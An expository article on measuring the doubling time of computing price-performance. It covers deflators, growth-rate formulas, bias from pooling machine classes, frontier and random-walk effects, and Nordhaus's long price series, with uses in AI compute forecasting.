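# Estimating Doubling Times of Computing Cost from Mixed Hardware Price Data

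## What a doubling time of computing cost measures

The cost of computation is the price of having a machine carry out a given amount of arithmetic. It has fallen steeply since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. Economists, computer scientists and AI forecasters usually express the pace of that fall as a doubling time, which is the number of years it takes for computing performance per inflation-adjusted dollar, or price-performance, to double. The cost of computation is the inverse of price-performance, so it halves over the same period.

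Published doubling times range from under one year to more than four. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 computing devices, and its rate for 1985 to 1995 amounts to a doubling every 0.93 years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, fitted a line to 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and got 2.46 years. Of the earlier graphics chip studies it reviewed, the Median Group found 1.5 years and Bergal found 4.4. Those two studied much the same kind of chip, so a real change in the speed of progress can't fully explain the difference. Estimates depend heavily on which machines researchers include, how they measure performance and whose prices they use. Some of the apparent disagreement comes only from confusing different units.

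### What goes into one data point

Each entry in a price dataset needs a machine, a date, a performance score, a price and a deflator, which is a price index that converts dollars of one year into dollars of another. For example, Epoch AI's series on AI chip sales prices the NVIDIA H100, a chip for training and running AI models, at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The chip's specification stayed the same, so its performance per dollar rose by 15% before adjusting for inflation. But other prices rose over those years. When Epoch AI uses the consumer price index to convert all prices to late-2025 dollars, an H100 sold in early 2023 gives 0.80 times the performance per dollar of one sold at the end of 2025, so the rise becomes 25%. Across all the AI chips in the series, the same adjustment raises yearly growth in performance per dollar from 45% to 49%.

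Researchers deflate by different indexes. Nordhaus uses the price index for gross domestic product and, as an alternative, the wage rate, which turns the cost of a computation into hours of work. The choice greatly changes the measured total improvement but only slightly changes the yearly growth rate. Between 1850 and 2006, price-performance improved about 7 trillion-fold against general prices, or 19.1% a year, and 73 trillion-fold against wages, or 20.6% a year.

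The date also needs a definition. Epoch AI lists each of 470 graphics chips once, by year of release, but its sales series includes a chip in every quarter when customers buy it.

### The classes of machine

A mainframe is a large central computer that many users in an organization, such as a bank or government office, share mostly for records and transactions. A desktop computer serves one person and comes as a complete package with storage, ports and software. A supercomputer joins thousands of processors through a fast network to work on very large problems such as climate simulation. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, entered the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking at the top in June 2026 (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026) and still led in November (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). It has 13,789,440 cores at 304 per processor,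 or 45,360 processors.

The remaining classes are parts rather than whole machines. A central processor, or CPU, is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's programs. A graphics chip, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once. Its original purpose was to draw images, but from about 2006 programmers could use it for other work. A datacenter AI chip does the same kind of parallel arithmetic but is made for companies that train and run AI models. Some of these chips, like the H100, descend from graphics chips, and others, like Google's TPU, are custom designs.

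Whole machines contain parts that may also be priced separately. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh in the June 2026 ranking, combines Intel CPUs with H100 GPUs, so a dataset that includes both Eagle and the H100 counts the same chip twice, at two different prices.

### Which performance, and which price

Peak performance is calculated from a chip's specification. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls it a "paper computation" and an upper bound. For example, an Intel Itanium 2 processor ticks 1.5 billion times a second and can finish four floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) per tick, so its peak is 6 billion floating-point operations per second, or 6 gigaFLOP/s. Benchmark performance is the speed a machine reaches when running an actual program. The main TOP500 ranking uses Linpack, which solves a large system of linear equations.

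LineShine's scores differ widely from test to test. Its peak is 2.736 exaFLOP/s, an exaFLOP/s being a billion billion operations per second. It reached 2.198 on Linpack, about 80% of peak, but only 0.022 on HPCG, a test closer to the data-heavy work of real scientific programs. That is less than 1% of peak. On a mixed-precision test it scored 7.92, well above the peak, because the peak counts arithmetic on 64-bit numbers and the mixed-precision test allows shorter ones, which are quicker to process. (The labels FP64, FP32 and FP16 give the number of bits in each number.) The highest of these scores is 360 times the lowest, although the machine and its price are the same. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* acknowledges that Linpack does not capture a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can".

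A gap of this kind doesn't affect the estimated growth rate if it is the same for every machine in the sample, because it moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. It can distort the growth rate when old machines have one kind of score and new machines another, or when the share of peak performance that real programs reach changes over the years.

The result also depends on which price is used. In late 2005, an Intel Pentium 4 processor cost $218, and the Dell desktop computer around it cost $809. Dividing the same performance by each price makes the chip 3.7 times as cost-effective as the computer. Nordhaus also calculated how this difference could affect a trend. If computation made up all the value of a 1965 machine but only a quarter of the value of a 2005 machine, with drives, software, assembly and so on making up the rest, leaving out those other components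 would raise the measured fall in price from 45% to 48% a year. Epoch AI's sales series counts the price of the chip on its card or module but leaves out the server. For Google's chips, it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, since Google did not sell the chips to outsiders for most of the period.

Nordhaus's own price is a user cost, the expense of running the machine for a given time. He includes 10% a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, assumes 2,000 hours of use a year, and adds operating costs. A $1,000 machine therefore costs $200 a year in capital, or ten cents an hour before operating costs.

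### Two ways to get a growth rate

The quickest method compares the first value with the last. If price-performance stands at B in the first year and at E after n years, the compound yearly rate r is

r = (E / B)^(1/n) − 1

MeasuringWorth's *Note on Computation of Annualized Growth Rates*, written for users of historical price data, takes a value that grows from 100 to 110.25 in two years, which makes r 5%. The logarithmic growth rate g for the same two values is

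g = ln(E / B) / n

and comes to 4.88%. Its attraction is symmetry. Going backwards from 110.25 to 100, the compound method gives a fall of 4.76% a year, a different figure from the 5% rise, while the logarithmic rate is again 4.88% with a minus sign.

Either formula ignores everything between the endpoints. The alternative is to take the logarithm of every observation and fit a straight line through them by least squares:

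ln y(t) = a + b·t, with r = exp(b) − 1

Here y(t) is price-performance at time t, a sets the height of the line, and the slope b is the logarithmic growth rate. UNCTAD's *Calculation methods* gives this formula for trade statistics. The World Bank's *Methodologies* prefers it whenever a series is long enough, but warns that the result may not match the growth between any two particular dates. With base-10 logarithms, the slope is in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year.

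The two methods can give different answers on the same data. In Epoch AI's sales series, price-performance rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ to about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Bit-operations are peak operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Those endpoints, eleven quarters apart, imply growth of about 40% a year and a doubling time of a little over two years. The straight line through all twelve quarters gives 49% and 1.7 years. Price-performance fell slightly just after the first quarter of the series and nearly levelled off in the last, so the endpoints understate the growth in between.

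### From growth rates to doubling times

At a constant logarithmic rate g, price-performance doubles when g multiplied by the number of years reaches ln 2, which is 0.693. Hence

doubling time = 0.693 / g = 0.301 / m

where m is the rate in orders of magnitude per year and 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. An ordinary percentage has to become a logarithmic rate first. For a yearly rise r in price-performance, g = ln(1 + r). For a yearly fall f in cost, g = −ln(1 − f).

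Most mistakes come from putting a number into the wrong formula. The table shows the doubling time for four rates under each possible reading, with the correct one in bold.

| Rate per year | As a logarithmic rate | As orders of magnitude | As a rise in price-performance | As a fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.743 (Nordhaus, 1985–1995) | **0.93 years** | 0.41 | 1.25 | 0.51 |
| 0.195 (Epoch AI, upper bound for machine-learning graphics chips) | 3.55 | **1.54 years** | 3.89 | 3.20 |
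| 0.24 (a price index falling 24% a year) | 2.89 | 1.25 | 3.22 | **2.53 years** |
| 0.49 (Epoch AI, AI chips since 2023) | 1.41 | 0.61 | **1.74 years** | 1.03 |

Nordhaus's 74.3% is a logarithmic rate. After a year at that rate, cost is e^(−0.743), or 48%, of its starting value, and a dollar buys 2.1 times as much. Nordhaus calls the figure a rate of decline in cost, which invites the reading in the last column, where a literal fall of 74.3% would leave about a quarter of the cost after one year, or nearly two doublings. Nordhaus points out in a footnote that the distinction hardly matters for rates of 2% or 3% a year, but it matters a great deal at the rates common in computing.

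The 0.195 is in orders of magnitude per year, so it means growth by a factor of 10^0.195, or about 1.57, each year. This is 57% annual growth, though the figure is easy to mistake for 19.5%.

The 24% is an annual fall in cost, which can be mistaken for an equal rise in price-performance. If the cost of a computation falls to 0.76 of its former level, a dollar buys 1 / 0.76 = 1.32 times as much computation. Price-performance therefore rises 32% a year and doubles in 2.5 years. Treating the 24% as the rise would give a doubling time of 3.2 years.

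### Why AI forecasters need the number

Many AI forecasts start from how much computation developers will be able to afford. Companies plan in dollars, so forecasters convert dollars into computation by multiplying hardware spending by price-performance, the length of the training run, and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Epoch AI's projection of how many AI models will exist at each scale varies investment between its three scenarios but uses the same hardware price-performance in all of them, so any error in that figure affects every scenario. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) converted OpenAI's own forecast of its spending to 2030 into computation by assuming that computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. They acknowledge that their estimates for past years involve guesswork about which chips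 OpenAI used, how fully it used them, and at what price.

The relation also allows a rough check. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models grows 5-fold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second gives growth of about 1.4-fold a year in computation per dollar. This is close to the 1.49-fold that Epoch AI gets from chip prices, although the two figures do not cover the same years.

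A modest difference in doubling time has a large effect over decades. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, modelled when developers could afford the computation for an AI system that transforms the economy. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years from 2025. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares this with the 4.1 years implied by the forecasts of superforecasters (people with strong records in prediction contests) in a 2022 tournament. Between 2025 and 2050, computation becomes about 1,000 times cheaper under the first assumption and about 70 times cheaper under the second. Replacing Cotra's figures with the superforecasters' moved the model's median date from 2050 to around 2090. Slower growth in spending caused most of this shift, and the longer halving time was the other main cause.

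Yet the two halving times measure slightly different things. Cotra's includes efficiency gains specific to machine learning, while the superforecasters answered a question about the retail price of a widely used processor. Later evidence has not supported the slower figures. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by John Crox in which even Cotra's inputs underestimated the growth of effective compute, or computation adjusted for better algorithms.

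### The homogeneity assumption

A single doubling time for a mixed collection of machines depends on the homogeneity assumption, which authors rarely state. The assumption is that all the machines follow one trend, their performance scores are in one unit, and their prices are of one kind. A researcher who fits one line to the whole collection makes this assumption, because the same a and b must then apply to mainframes, desktop computers and graphics chips.

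Nordhaus and Epoch AI both question how well machines from different periods can be compared. Nordhaus writes that tasks and machines "differ enormously" over the period, and compares the exercise to measuring mice and men by how well they travel. Epoch AI excluded every graphics chip from before 2006, partly because most had no published figure for theoretical performance and partly because chips that could only draw pictures may not be comparable with later ones. Even machines of nearly the same date can differ widely in cost per unit of performance. Nordhaus estimates that an IBM supercomputer at its 2002 list price cost about 34 times as much by this measure as a 2004 Dell desktop. If a sample held mostly supercomputers in its early years and mostly desktops later on, the fitted line would climb even if neither kind of machine had become cheaper.

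## How mixing machine classes changes a fitted trend

A pooled estimate is a growth rate fitted to a mixed sample without separate terms for each machine class. Under least squares, it is a weighted average of the trends within the classes and the slope of a line through the class averages, so a changing mix of machines can change the fitted trend.

### The pooled slope as a weighted average

Let t_i be the date of machine i and y_i the base-10 logarithm of its price-performance. The least-squares slope through the whole sample is

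b = Σ (t_i − t̄)(y_i − ȳ) / Σ (t_i − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are averages over all machines. If machine i belongs to class g, its distance from the overall average date is the distance to its class's average date plus the distance from there to the overall average:

t_i − t̄ = (t_i − t̄_g) + (t̄_g − t̄)

The logarithm y_i splits in the same way. Putting both into the slope formula and multiplying out produces cross terms, which vanish because deviations from a class's own average add up to zero. The result is

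b = (Σ S_g b_g + S_B b_B) / (Σ S_g + S_B)

Here b_g is the slope of a line fitted to class g alone, and S_g is the sum of (t_i − t̄_g)² over the machines in that class. S_g is large when the class has many machines or when their dates cover a long period, and it does not depend on how much people spend on the class. If two classes have the same number of machines per year, one with thirty years of data gets 27 times the weight of one with ten. A class whose machines all date from one year has an S_g of zero, so it adds nothing to the within-class part, however many machines it contains. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) gives the general rule that groups get more weight when the explanatory variable, here the date, varies more within them.

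The remaining two terms describe the differences between classes. S_B is the sum of n_g(t̄_g − t̄)² over the classes, where n_g is the number of machines in class g. b_B is the slope of the line through the class averages, and the fit must weight each class by its number of machines. *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026), which derives a similar split for studies of causal chains, shows that the formula fails if all groups count equally.

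The composition effect is the difference between b and the within-class average, Σ S_g b_g / Σ S_g. It is zero if the classes have the same average date, which makes S_B zero, or if b_B equals the within-class average.

### Two classes, one rate of progress

Suppose two classes each improve by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, a doubling every 2.5 years, and at any given date the cheaper class gives ten times as much performance per dollar. A researcher collects data on ten machines a year from year 0 to year 10. The number from the more expensive class falls by one each year, from ten in year 0 to none in year 10, and the rest are from the cheaper class. Each class has 55 machines in total. The average date is year 3 for the more expensive class and year 7 for the cheaper one. S_g is 330 for each class, and S_B is 110 × 2² = 440.

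Over the four years between the class averages, price-performance rises by 4 × 0.12 through progress and by a further 1 through the tenfold gap. This makes b_B 1.48 / 4 = 0.37, and the pooled slope is

b = (330 × 0.12 + 330 × 0.12 + 440 × 0.37) / 1,100 = 0.22

The doubling time is then 1.4 years, although neither class doubles in less than 2.5 years. A quicker calculation gives the same result. The cheaper class's share of the sample grows by ten percentage points a year, and a complete shift to that class would add one order of magnitude, so the changing mix adds 0.10 orders of magnitude a year to the 0.12 within each class.

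If the sample moves toward a class that gives a third as much computing per dollar, the shift subtracts 0.048 a year from the slope, since the base-10 logarithm of one third is −0.477. The slope falls to 0.072 and the doubling time rises to 4.2 years. If the second class gave less than about a sixteenth as much per dollar, the fitted line would slope downward even though every class of machine improved. The course text *Centering; ecological fallacy; hybrid model; FE v. RE* simulates such a reversal with thirty groups of ten observations. The true slope within each group is 1, but the groups' levels fall by 1.1 for every increase of 1 along the horizontal axis, and a single line fitted to all 300 points slopes down.

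Ordinary error bars give no warning. Suppose individual machines scatter around their class's line with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of two. The first example then gives these results:

| Fit | Slope | Standard error | Doubling time (two standard errors either way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line for all machines | 0.22 | 0.015 | 1.4 years (1.2–1.6) |
| One slope, a separate intercept for each class | 0.12 | 0.012 | 2.5 years (2.1–3.1) |
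| A separate line for each class | 0.12 | 0.017 | 2.5 years (2.0–3.5) |

The pooled interval excludes the true rate by a wide margin. Adding data from more machines in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### Four ways the homogeneity assumption fails

In the example, the classes have different levels and the mix of classes changes over time. The direct remedy is to fit y_i = a_g + b·t_i, which gives each class its own intercept a_g but a shared slope b. The fitted lines are parallel. The course slides *Multilevel Modeling* describe the same pattern for test scores in different schools. The fit uses only changes within classes, so the S_B term drops out and the slope is 0.12.

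Fitting a separate intercept for each class discards 440 of the 1,100 units of date spread. With unchanged scatter, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1,100 / 660), or about 29%. In the table it shrinks, because the intercepts also remove the tenfold gap between classes from the scatter. The loss is more serious when each class covers only a few years, since most of the date spread then lies between classes.

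A simpler check is to refit the trend with one class left out at a time. If leaving out a class changes the slope a lot, that class strongly influences the result. The refit alone doesn't show whether this is because the class has an unusual cost level, a different rate of progress, or simply the longest record. Each refit also uses fewer machines, so small changes may be noise.

A multilevel model treats the class intercepts as draws from a common distribution and pulls those of poorly measured classes toward the average. In the simplest version, random-effects regression, the estimate is a weighted average of the pooled and separate-intercept results (Machielsen 2025, *Random Effects Regression*), so in the two-class example it would fall between 0.12 and 0.22. The method gains precision by assuming that a class's level is unrelated to the dates of its machines, but that assumption fails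 when a sample shifts over time from expensive classes to cheap ones. Two or three classes are also too few to estimate how widely class levels vary. The method suits a dataset with many small classes better than one with a few large ones.

Unequal slopes are a different failure, and class intercepts do not cure it. If one class doubles every two years and another every four, a shared slope is an average with weights S_g, which may describe neither. Class-by-time terms let the slope vary as well: y_i = a_g + b_g·t_i. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, then compares the separate lines with the single line:

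F = [(R₁ − R₂) / 2(G − 1)] / [R₂ / (N − 2G)]

R₁ is the sum of squared residuals from one line for all N machines, and R₂ is the sum from separate lines for the G classes. A large F means that separate lines fit much better than expected by chance. But the test covers intercepts and slopes together, so in the example it would reject the single line even though the slopes are identical. To test the slopes alone, a researcher has to take R₁ from the fit with a separate intercept for each class and one shared slope, and replace 2(G − 1) with G − 1.

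Fitting a separate slope to each class makes each slope less precise. Each class in the example has only 330 of the 1,100 units of date spread, and the standard error of the difference between the two slopes is 0.023. If one class doubled every 2.5 years and the other every 1.8, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about half the time. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence for a common trend, especially when some classes contain only a dozen machines.

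Changing the unit of performance can distort the trend even within one class. Suppose a dataset records chips' speed on 32-bit numbers for five years and on 16-bit numbers for the next five, and every chip is twice as fast on 16-bit numbers. If the dates are spread evenly, three quarters of their variance lies between the two halves, and the switch raises the fitted trend from the true 0.12 orders of magnitude per year to 0.165. The doubling time then appears to be 1.8 years instead of 2.5.

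Using a single unit avoids the problem but may exclude many machines. Fitting a separate intercept for each unit also works, but when each unit covers half the period, this leaves only the variance in dates within each half to estimate the trend. That is a quarter of the total variance, so the standard error doubles at the same scatter. Machines with scores in both units are more useful because they give the conversion factor directly. If that factor changes over time, as it does when the share of peak speed that real programs reach changes, the researcher needs such machines from several dates.

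Mixing different kinds of price distorts the trend in the same way. The 2005 Dell computer cost 3.7 times as much as the processor inside it. If a ten-year dataset switched halfway from whole computers to bare chips, a gap of that size would turn a true doubling time of 2.5 years into a fitted one of 1.5. Giving each kind of price its own intercept removes a constant gap, but reduces precision as much as an intercept for each unit does. If the processor's share of the computer's price changes over time, each kind of price also needs its own time trend.

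Machine class, performance unit and kind of price often change together. Supercomputers tend to be listed with a Linpack score and a contract price, and graphics chips with a peak speed and a list price. A separate intercept for each class then absorbs all the constant differences between them. This is enough to estimate the slope, but the intercepts don't separate the real difference in computing cost from the differences caused by the units and kinds of price.

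### Why the best machines can follow another trend

A frontier series keeps only the best machine available at each date. It rises at the same rate as the average only if the gap between the best and the average stays constant. Suppose the machines released each year are normally distributed around their average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The best of ten machines is then, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above it. If the average improves by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year while annual releases grow from ten to a hundred over a decade, the best machine gains an extra 0.029 a year and doubles every 2.0 years, compared with 2.5 for the average. A widening spread also makes the frontier rise faster. With ten releases every year and a standard deviation that grows from 0.3 to 0.6 over the decade, the frontier doubles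 every 1.8 years.

A best-so-far series can rise without any progress. Wergen (2012) explains in *Records in stochastic processes* that in a series of independent draws from an unchanging distribution, the chance that the nth draw exceeds all earlier ones is 1/n. A hundred machines from a stagnant class would therefore include about five record-setters, counting the first machine, and most would come early. On a graph, they look like gradually slowing progress. If the distribution improves steadily, the chance of a record instead settles at a constant, and the best-so-far series eventually improves at the same rate as the average.

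Growth in the number of entrants can also keep records coming at a steady rate. *Records in a changing world* describes an analysis of Olympic records in which the statistician Yang estimated that the pool of athletes grew by about 8% from one Games to the next. That growth alone would produce a record at only about 7% of Games, far below the actual rate, so later authors added improvement in the athletes to the explanation. The same comparison for computing requires a count of all the machines released each year, which a dataset of only the best machines does not include.

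Component catalogs show the gap between frontier and typical products widening. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million product records from two electronics distributors to follow 204 technical specifications. For each, it compared a high-end benchmark, roughly the top 5% of products, with the median product. The ratio between the two grew in 179 cases, and in the median case it grew 2.36-fold. One type of programmable chip had nine years with no advance at the frontier, and in those years the typical specification among the lower three quarters of products fell by an average of 0.195 orders of magnitude. The data cover performance but not prices.

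Their frontiers also moved in jumps. In a closer study of 29 specifications, 49 of 63 episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. The growth rate between two frontier machines can therefore depend heavily on whether the period begins just before or just after a jump.

### When errors persist

The standard errors in the table above assume that each machine's deviation from the trend is independent of the others, which is rarely true of yearly cost series. A chip shortage or a new manufacturing process can shift prices for years, affecting every machine released in that time.

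Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, contrast two models of this. In the usual trend regression,

y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t

y is the natural logarithm of unit cost, μ its yearly change, and e_t a disturbance that affects only year t. Their alternative is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

In this model, each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock n_t stays in the series permanently. The natural estimate of μ is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, which is the endpoint formula. The observations in between cancel out of this estimate, but measuring the size of the yearly shocks still requires them.

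Ordinary regression can give badly misleading results when applied to a random walk. A straight line fitted to a random walk with no drift typically accounts for about 44% of its variation, however long the series. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) found that conventional tests on such series are strongly biased toward detecting a trend. When the series has a drift, the reported standard error is still too small, by a factor of about 1.2 times the square root of the number of yearly observations, or more than seven for 38 years of data. A dataset with many machines in each year falls between a random walk and fully independent observations, because part of the scatter is specific to individual machines.

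The Chow test is also affected because it is an F test. *Trends versus random walks in time series analysis* (1988) shows that standard F tests discriminate poorly between a trend and a random walk. It recommends using the Durbin–Watson statistic, which measures how closely each residual resembles the one before it, as a warning sign. A value near 2 suggests no link between neighbouring years, and a value near 0 suggests strong persistence.

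Farmer and Lafond tested their model on costs, and in a few cases prices, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. They began with 66 technologies, from chemicals and milk to solar modules and computer hardware, and kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant fall. Three of their hardware series appear below. The doubling times and ranges are calculated from their estimates. The standard error is the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly shocks) divided by the square root of the number of yearly changes.

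| Technology | Years of data | Yearly fall in log cost | Volatility | Doubling time (two standard errors either way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.4 years (1.2–1.6) |
| DRAM memory | 37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.5 years (1.2–2.1) |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 1.2 years (1.0–1.6) |

Even several decades of consistent data leave the underlying rate quite uncertain. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, so the problem is worse in computing than in most industries.

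To test the model they put themselves at each past date in turn, estimated the drift and volatility from the latest five yearly changes, and forecast the cost up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. If yearly shocks are independent, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

for a forecast τ years ahead from m yearly changes. The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast reaches. The fraction in front allows for estimating the volatility from few observations. With five yearly changes, a forecast ten years ahead has a typical error of 7.7 times the yearly volatility. With sixteen it is 4.3 times.

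The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. This would widen the ranges in the hardware table by about another 38%. The 63% figure is uncertain, because averaging estimates from the individual technologies gave only about 25%, which they tested and rejected as too low to explain the forecast errors. They say that most of the series are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified. They also found some evidence that progress more than eleven years ahead was slower than forecast.

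Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production instead of time, does little to avoid this problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two methods' forecast errors usually have the same sign and a similar size.

The data also clearly break the homogeneity assumption, since televisions improved greatly in quality over the years and some series record costs while others record prices. Farmer and Lafond treat these inconsistencies as added noise, and forecast errors grew in much the same way when they dropped a random half of the technologies. But they never fit one growth rate to the whole collection. They give each technology its own drift and volatility, and assume only that the general form of the process and the carry-over of shocks are common to all. Their results therefore support combining forecast errors from different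 technologies, which requires much weaker assumptions than fitting one trend line to mainframes and graphics chips.

### When pooling is right

Separate class trends can miss a fall in cost that buyers experience when they switch classes. Someone who needs a calculation done may not care which machine does it. Suppose the buyers in the first two-class example switched to the cheaper class at the same pace as the sample, and the machines did the same work equally well. Their performance per dollar then rose by 2.2 orders of magnitude in ten years, including 1 from switching. The pooled slope of 0.22 matches this rise, while the within-class slope of 0.12 leaves out nearly half of it.

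Farmer and Lafond give a similar example of substitution outside computing. They compare solar modules, whose cost falls about 10% a year, with a hypothetical competitor that costs a third as much in 2013 and whose cost stays flat on average. The expected costs cross around 2024, so a buyer who always takes the cheaper option would see a flat cost until then and a 10% yearly fall afterward. Neither technology's trend alone would describe the buyer's costs over the whole period.

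A pooled slope measures what buyers gained only if the mix of machines in the sample matches what they bought. Datasets often reflect what manufacturers released instead. For instance, M'Hamdi and Jeong have no sales quantities, so they weight every catalog listing equally, and a chip with a million buyers counts the same as one with a hundred.

The performance measure must also include what the buyers wanted. If they move toward machines that do a third as much arithmetic per dollar, they are probably paying for something else, such as more memory or a faster network. The pooled doubling time of 4.2 years would then understate their gain.

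A switch between classes happens once, so forecasting requires extra care. After the last buyer in the example has moved to the cheaper class, price-performance again grows at 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Extending the pooled rate of 0.22 for another ten years would overstate price-performance tenfold.

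## Nordhaus's price series from hand calculation to 2006

Nordhaus's price series, the longest for computing, runs from hand calculation by clerks to the personal computers of 2006. He built it to compare the rapid progress of the 1990s with earlier periods, and found that progress had been extremely fast since the mid-1940s. This fast progress began about two decades before Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. Coyle and Hampton (2023) later extended the analysis to cloud computing and newer kinds of chip in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*.

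The series pools mechanical calculators, mainframes, minicomputers (mid-sized machines for a department or laboratory) and desktop computers, without separate terms for each class. Its growth rates therefore depend on the assumption that these classes are homogeneous.

### The machines and their records

Nordhaus used 235 observations from his 253 devices in the price regression. The evidence is weakest for the earliest machines. He collected data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates of the same early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three.

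Early prices are uncertain too. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), a working-paper version of the study with 187 machines, includes the full list and notes on individual entries. The price of the Zuse Z1, a German mechanical computer of 1938, is the cost of rebuilding it, in 1989 marks. Sources put the cost of EDSAC, a 1949 machine at the University of Cambridge, anywhere from £2,500 to $1 million, and the list uses $100,000. Machines built after 1945 are better documented. US Army surveys cover the years to 1961, studies by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation run to 1966, and a compilation by John McCallum continues to 2003.

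Hand calculation is a reasonable baseline because few people had anything else. Manufacturers had built only about 690 calculating machines by 1880. In a 1909 test by Burroughs, which sold adding machines, a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with one.

Even a simple comparison between the abacus and hand calculation depends on the operator. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus user averaged 75 seconds on addition problems that took an expert with an electric calculator 120 seconds. The result implies that an abacus is about 4.5 times as fast as pencil and paper. But the lowest grade of the Japanese abacus licence required a speed only about 10% above hand calculation.

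### Chaining the performance tests

No single test can compare a clerk with a Pentium, so Nordhaus used chaining, which links different performance tests into one index through machines that have scores on more than one of the tests. The index equals one for a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

For calculators from before about 1944, the main measure is addition time, with numbers of the same length on every machine. Most early calculators could not multiply, so Nordhaus treats multiplication as repeated addition. The link to electronic computers is a formula by Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University:

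power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The denominator is the average time per operation in a program with seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator represents the information each operation delivers, and it grows with the machine's memory and its word length, the number of bits it handles at once. Memory has little effect, since a thousandfold increase adds only ten to the numerator.

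For machines from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus also used a formula that Knight fitted to the mix of operations in real scientific and commercial programs. In Nordhaus's 2002 summary it is roughly

power ≈ 10⁶ × √[(word length − 7) × memory / (calculation time + input-output time)]

In this version memory matters much more, because four times as much of it doubles the score.

The next measure is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, which computer centers used to compare mainframes. The VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer of the late 1970s, is by convention a 1 MIPS machine. In Nordhaus's units, it is about 150 million times as powerful as a person calculating by hand.

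Later machines have benchmark scores. Dhrystone, from 1984, is a short artificial program. The SPEC suites that followed contain real tasks such as file compression, chess and weather modeling. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), the earliest of the working papers, counts 1,758 Dhrystones as 1 MIPS, one point on the 1995 SPEC suite as 40 MIPS, and one point on the 2000 suite as 4 MIPS.

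For example, the 2002 list rates a Dell desktop with a 1.7-gigahertz processor at 2,760 MIPS. Multiplying by 150 million gives 4.1 × 10¹¹, the value the 2007 article reports for a Dell of that speed relative to hand calculation.

An error in any link affects every machine beyond it, so a trend line that crosses the link becomes too steep or too flat. The formulas for the 1950s to 1970s were particularly hard to join. In the 2002 version, Nordhaus multiplied the scores based on Knight's formula by 22.74, an average ratio calculated without outliers. For many machines, he then took the geometric mean of the result and the Moravec score.

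### From a purchase price to the cost of a computation

With Nordhaus's yearly charges of 10% each for interest and depreciation, and 2,000 hours of use, the cost of one computation is

cost = [P × (0.10 + 0.10) / 2,000 + operating cost per hour] / (3,600 × power)

where P is the purchase price in constant dollars, power is in computations per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For hand calculation, the cost is simply a wage. A million units of hand computing take a million seconds, or 278 hours, and cost $458 in 2006 dollars, which is about $1.65 an hour.

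Interest and depreciation rates hardly affect the growth rate, because they scale every machine's capital cost equally. Operating costs matter more, because they do not fall as fast as hardware prices. In Nordhaus's 2002 list, operating costs make up about a fifth of the total for the IBM PC of 1981 and nearly two thirds for a $1,110 Dell of 2002. Between these two machines, capital cost per computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 54% a year, but total cost fell at 50%. The doubling time is 1.3 years using capital cost and 1.4 years using total cost.

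The fixed 2,000 hours a year is a bigger simplification, because some early computers ran around the clock. At 6,000 hours a year, their capital cost per computation would be a third of what the formula gives. If mainframes generally ran longer hours than desktop computers, the series overstates both the cost advantage of desktops and the gain from a shift toward them.

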